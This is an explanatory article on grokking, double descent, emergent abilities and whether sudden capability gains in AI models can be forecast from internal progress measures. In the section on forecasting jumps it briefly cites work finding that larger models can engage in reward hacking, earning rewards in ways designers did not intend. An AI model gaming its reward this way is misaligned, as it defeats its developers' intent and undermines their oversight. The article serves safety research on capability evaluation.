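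"Unifying Grokking and Double Descent" models learning with three patterns: a fast heuristic that generalizes well, a slightly slower pattern that memorizes, and a slow pattern that generalizes well. If the heuristic works on many examples, test accuracy rises, falls as memorization takes over, and rises again, which is double descent. If the heuristic works on almost no examples and the slow pattern works on all of them, the result is grokking. Changing $\gamma$, the share of examples a pattern works on, for the heuristic and the slow pattern is enough to turn one curve into the other.

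The model reproduces both curves, but it assumes what most needs explaining, that training prefers the slow pattern, which generalizes. Suppose the memorizing pattern has $g=0$, the slow one has $g=1$, and both fit every training example. The basic model averages them, so test accuracy would stay at 50% forever. Davies and colleagues add the preference as an assumption so that accuracy can reach 100%. The circuit-efficiency theory is an attempt to explain that preference.

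They also predicted that grokking would appear as model size increases, as double descent does. They trained transformers of different widths on division for 400,000 steps each. As width increased, training accuracy rose first and test accuracy later, while test loss rose and then fell.

Interventions support a link between grokking and double descent better than similar curves do. Davies and colleagues report that Heckel and Yilmaz (2020) eliminated epoch-wise double descent by adjusting the learning rates of different layers, and that Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, avoided it by removing slowly learned features or making networks learn them faster. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues similarly made their toy network generalize sooner by making its embeddings learn faster relative to its decoder. Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-scale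 Feature Learning Dynamics*, derived epoch-wise double descent from different learning speeds in a linear model, and Levi and colleagues later did much the same for grokking.

*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) reports another parallel between grokking and double descent. It estimates the complexity of a network's predictions separately for training and test inputs. The two estimates diverged when test error kept falling after training performance was perfect, and also in an experiment on double descent across model sizes.

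### Competing circuits across model sizes

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, extend the circuit-efficiency theory to models of different sizes. Larger models can memorize more examples, and in their experiments larger models also needed fewer examples to grok. The outcome depends on how the training set compares with both limits:

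| Training set | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Too large for the model to memorize | Memorizes part of it, then generalizes to some extent |
| Small enough to memorize, below the critical dataset size | Only memorizes |
| Small enough to memorize, near the critical size | Generalizes partly, after a delay |
| Small enough to memorize, above the critical size | Groks |

Huang and colleagues call the outcome in the first row "progression". They call pure memorization "ungrokking", although these networks never learned the rule.

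If the training set is small, making the model larger can take it through all four rows in order, so that test accuracy rises, falls and rises again. The team tested this on addition modulo 113, using one-layer transformers with widths from 4 to 100 and 11 random starts for each setting. With 2,600 training examples, accuracy fell to zero at widths of about 24 to 40 before recovering. With 3,000, accuracy only dipped between widths 28 and 36, and with 4,000 or 5,000, it rose steadily.

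They then replaced $a+b$ with $(a+b)^2$, expecting the harder rule to raise the critical dataset size and deepen the dip. With 3,000 examples, accuracy now fell to zero at width 24.

These experiments connect grokking to double descent across model sizes, but not to a rise and fall within one run. They also distinguish grokking from progression, another kind of late generalization. Progression can look like grokking on a plot of test accuracy, but it starts before the model has fitted its training data. It also lowers the training loss directly, and the weight norm rises, whereas the norm fell in Huang and colleagues' grokking runs. The norm alone can't distinguish the two in general, because other networks have grokked while their weight norm rose. Huang and colleagues tested only algorithmic tasks.

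### The case against one mechanism

The clearest difference is that the usual image experiments include false labels, and fitting them harms test performance, while every label in the division run is true. Test loss in the division run rises because the network becomes more confident in wrong answers to unseen questions.

Weight decay also affects grokking and double descent differently. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that in earlier work on double descent, weight decay limited what a network could fit and could prevent the network from learning slower features. In grokking, it usually makes generalization happen sooner. They speculate that it does so by hindering memorization.

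Chou and colleagues make the most direct comparison, because they applied the same measurements to grokking and double descent. In networks that grokked addition, permutations or sparse parity, the representation improved gradually throughout training. Between 5 and 50% of the total fall in critical dimension on test data, which reflects this improvement, came before test accuracy began to rise. This counts against a strict version of the lazy-to-rich theory, in which features don't improve until test accuracy does. In their double descent example, an image network trained with false labels, the representation got worse as test accuracy fell. While accuracy recovered, updates to the readout followed the false labels more closely than the true ones. This is one example of double descent, and others may work differently.

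Double descent may have several causes. *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (2024) found that it can arise in two-layer linear networks under conditions that don't exist in one-layer models. Double descent and grokking may well both involve different learning speeds, but that description also fits linear regression. It doesn't specify what the network learns slowly or why training eventually favours it, and the answers may differ between networks trained on division tables and those trained on mislabelled photographs.

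## Can sudden capability gains be predicted?

Grokking interests AI safety researchers because it affects how far they can trust tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a toxic chemical. If capabilities can appear abruptly, a model that fails such a test today might pass it after slightly more training. But in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, most of the rule for addition formed before accuracy on unseen examples rose. If dangerous capabilities also form inside a model before they show in its behaviour, inspecting its internals could warn developers of them.

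### Hidden progress on parities

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea of a progress measure using sparse parity, a task in which only a few of the input bits determine the answer. If three of 50 bits are relevant, there are 19,600 possible sets of three. Any wrong set gives the right answer only half the time, even if it contains two of the three relevant bits.

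Many kinds of network learned the task anyway. For most of them, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell rapidly. The evidence suggests that they were not finding the right bits by random search, although the sudden drop makes it look that way. None of a million runs succeeded near the start, whereas some would have if the search were random. Networks with the same starting weights also took similar times to learn, even when they trained on different examples.

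Barak and colleagues instead found that the gradient slightly favours the relevant bits from the first step. Their simplest case is a single ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1. With five bits, two of them relevant, the average gradient is three times as large for a relevant bit as for an irrelevant one, and has the opposite sign. The difference gets smaller as the number of bits grows, but it accumulates over many steps. To track it, the team measured the largest change in any weight since the start of training:

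$$\rho(t)=\max_i|w_i(t)-w_i(0)|$$

This measure grew during the plateau, while loss and accuracy barely changed, and it distinguished these networks from ones trained on noise. Computing it doesn't require knowing which bits matter. However, weights also move a long way when a network memorizes, so on other tasks a large value would be weaker evidence of progress toward generalization.

Most of these runs were not cases of grokking. Every batch contained new examples, so the networks had no fixed training set to memorize. The same task did produce grokking when the team used a small fixed training set and weight decay.

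Nanda and colleagues found the same contrast with five-digit addition. When every batch contained new sums, training and test loss fell together in several abrupt drops as the model learned to compute different digits of the answer. One drop wasn't visible in the average loss because it overlapped with another digit's. With only 700 training examples, the model grokked. A sudden gain can therefore happen without test performance lagging behind training performance.

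### From explaining a jump to forecasting one

Nanda and colleagues hoped that progress measures would help predict sudden changes in larger models. They cite Pan and colleagues (2022), who found that making a model as little as 30% larger can lead to reward hacking, in which a system earns rewards in ways its designers did not intend.

Restricted and excluded loss could not predict sudden capability gains, because they rely on an algorithm that Nanda and colleagues recovered from the finished network with a lot of manual work. They also apply to only one task. Nanda and colleagues say that they have no general way to identify the critical point at which behaviour will change. Without one, researchers can tell from a steadily rising measure that something is forming, but not when it will change the network's behaviour.

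They describe three ways in which the approach might still work for large models. Researchers might learn to understand most of a large model's behaviour. They might understand only fragments of it, using small models as a guide, which the team considers relatively plausible. Or they might find measures that work on any task and don't require understanding the mechanism.

### Jumps between model sizes

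*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes a different kind of jump. It calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion.

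A model's failure on a task can also be a poor guide to how a larger model will perform. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even with 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the reason. PaLM, a model of the same general design with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has $L$ digits, and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability $p^L$, while the expected number of wrong digits is $L(1-p)$. For a five-digit answer:

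| Chance of getting each digit right | Whole answer right | Expected wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3.1% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 16.8% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59.0% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily, but exact-match accuracy stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test set makes the rise look even more abrupt. On a 100-question test, the model in the first row would score exactly zero about 78% of the time.

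Multiple-choice tests can have a similar effect. If the probability a model assigns to the correct option rises from 49% to 51% on a two-option question, its score changes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on the metric, using GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When the team counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jumps became smooth improvements. With more test questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple choice. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the team used the Brier score. The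 92% figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two metrics, since widely used metrics will account for many claimed cases regardless of their effect.

Sparse data can also exaggerate a jump. The team had only four GPT-3 models, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. A steep but steady rise between those two sizes would look the same as a sudden one.

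### Why a better metric isn't enough

These results don't put the worry about unpredictable capabilities to rest, although Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reported Schaeffer's view that they perhaps could. Some tasks are all-or-nothing in practice. For example, a nearly correct program may not run at all. A smooth measure helps only if someone chooses it beforehand and knows what value corresponds to success. Wei and colleagues had already found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved in small models whose scores were still flat, but they could not use it to predict the model size at which the scores would rise. Quanta Magazine also reported that other scientists think the metric argument doesn't fully dispel the idea of emergence.

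*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported sudden gains but not all. Other studies have found sharp changes in continuous metrics, the loss on individual examples and models' internal representations.

Grokking on modular arithmetic is one of the cases where a gain still looks sudden under a continuous metric such as test loss. Someone watching test loss instead of accuracy would still have missed the rule forming in Nanda and colleagues' transformer. In linear regression, however, the jump comes from the threshold used to measure accuracy.

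### Which jumps grokking is evidence about

Grokking is direct evidence about sudden capability gains within one training run, mainly runs that repeat a small training set many times. Training changes the same weights step by step, so researchers can save copies along the way and look for the capability in earlier copies.

When a capability appears between one model size and the next, the two models were trained separately. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model did not grow out of a smaller one, so there is no plateau between them to inspect. Grokking therefore offers only indirect evidence about these jumps. Davies and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues, found that changing the width of small transformers can also make generalization appear, but they tested this on modular arithmetic.

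Released models differ in many ways, including their data, training methods and surrounding software. Outsiders see only the finished models, so a large gain between two releases may look sudden to them even if it was gradual during development. Such a gain is not evidence of grokking, and the existence of grokking is no reason to expect a large gain from the next release.

### Steep tests and a steady index

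Scores on ARC-AGI-3 are a recent example of a large gain between model releases. The benchmark places a model in unfamiliar environments, where it has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

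Astra's score rose to 99.9% on another harness, which preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared this figure with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for Sol from settings that let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long sessions. Measuring progress inside the network could not have predicted the gains from such changes, because the weights stayed the same.

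Scores on ARC-AGI-3 are also sharply divided, with recent entries in ARC Prize's results table all below 6% or above 97%. Scores on the older ARC-AGI-2 are more spread out. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 91.3% and 97.5%. Differences in harness may explain some of this gap.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure that combines results from many benchmarks into one number, has risen much more steadily. Epoch AI, the research organization that publishes it, finds that the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. However, a separate Epoch AI analysis found that the pace of progress nearly doubled around April 2024, from about 8 to about 15 points a year, so forecasts based on the earlier trend would have been too low.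 The index is also too imprecise to show small jumps. The 90% interval for o1-mini, one of those first reasoning models, is 5 points wide, or about four months of progress at the recent rate.

The steady index is compatible with the steep gains on single tests. Barez and colleagues describe a model by Michaud and colleagues (2023) in which networks learn many separate skills and may learn each one abruptly. Some skills are needed more often in the training data than others, so networks learn them at different times and the total loss falls smoothly. A steady average is therefore weak evidence that any one dangerous skill will emerge gradually.

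### Progress measures outside toy tasks

Barez and colleagues report some cases in language models where an internal change preceded a sudden gain in capability. Chen and colleagues (2024) found that attention patterns reflecting sentence structure formed before a model improved on a grammar test. Suppressing the patterns delayed the improvement, which is better evidence than timing alone that the patterns contributed to it. Zucchet and colleagues (2025) found that circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau, before the model's factual knowledge improved rapidly.

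But the review says that nearly all evidence for early warning is retrospective, meaning that researchers study a finished mechanism, choose a measure and then apply it to saved copies of the model from earlier in training. Howe's forecasts for handwritten digits and induction heads are exceptions because they preceded the training runs, but neither concerned a dangerous capability. The review also says that no study has shown that the quantitative findings on grokking transfer directly to large-scale pretraining.

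Looking for one part of a network that changes suddenly may not work either. The review cites controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually learned to continue repeated text, and their combined effect produced the abrupt change. Monitoring each head separately would have shown only gradual change.

### Grokking as a model of dangerous jumps

Grokking shows that behavioural tests can miss a capability that has already largely formed, which is one reason to use it as a model of sudden capability gains. The networks are also small enough for researchers to identify the hidden capability and repeat a training run many times. A warning method that fails even under these conditions is unlikely to work on a large language model.

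In grokking, however, memorized answers hide the rule the network is learning, and this may be rare elsewhere. It is less likely in pretraining, because most of the text is seldom repeated. Barak and colleagues' main parity runs were closer to pretraining, since every example was new, and progress was still hidden. But parity is an extreme task, in which finding only some of the relevant bits doesn't help at all. Most language tasks probably reward partial knowledge, so progress on them should be easier to see in the model's outputs.

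In modular addition, researchers knew which capability to look for and could examine a finished network that had it. With a new dangerous capability, they may not know what to look for or have such a network to examine. Grokking is therefore good evidence that internal warning signs can exist, but much weaker evidence that anyone would recognize them in time.

### What a successful forecast would have to show

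A convincing forecast would name the capability, the measure and the expected time or model size before the run reached that point. To justify the extra work, a forecast based on the model's internals would also have to give earlier or more reliable warnings than simpler methods that don't look inside the model. According to Barez and colleagues, Snell and colleagues (2024) used one such simpler method. They fine-tuned small models on a target task, which made the capability appear in weaker models than usual. They could then predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the capability, based on how this shift depended on the amount of fine-tuning data.

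A forecast's errors would also have to be acceptable for its purpose. Biderman and colleagues (2023) tried to forecast which training passages a language model would memorize. They argued for catching as many cases as possible, because a false alarm wastes only a small trial run, while a missed case means training a full model that leaks the passage. The same reasoning applies to dangerous capabilities, unless false alarms become so frequent that developers start ignoring them.

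A warning is useful only if developers act on it. Barez and colleagues propose that developers set an acceptable range for a measure before training, decide what to do if the measure falls outside it, and test the model again after intervening. Researchers have demonstrated individual steps, but no published system carries out all of them at scale.
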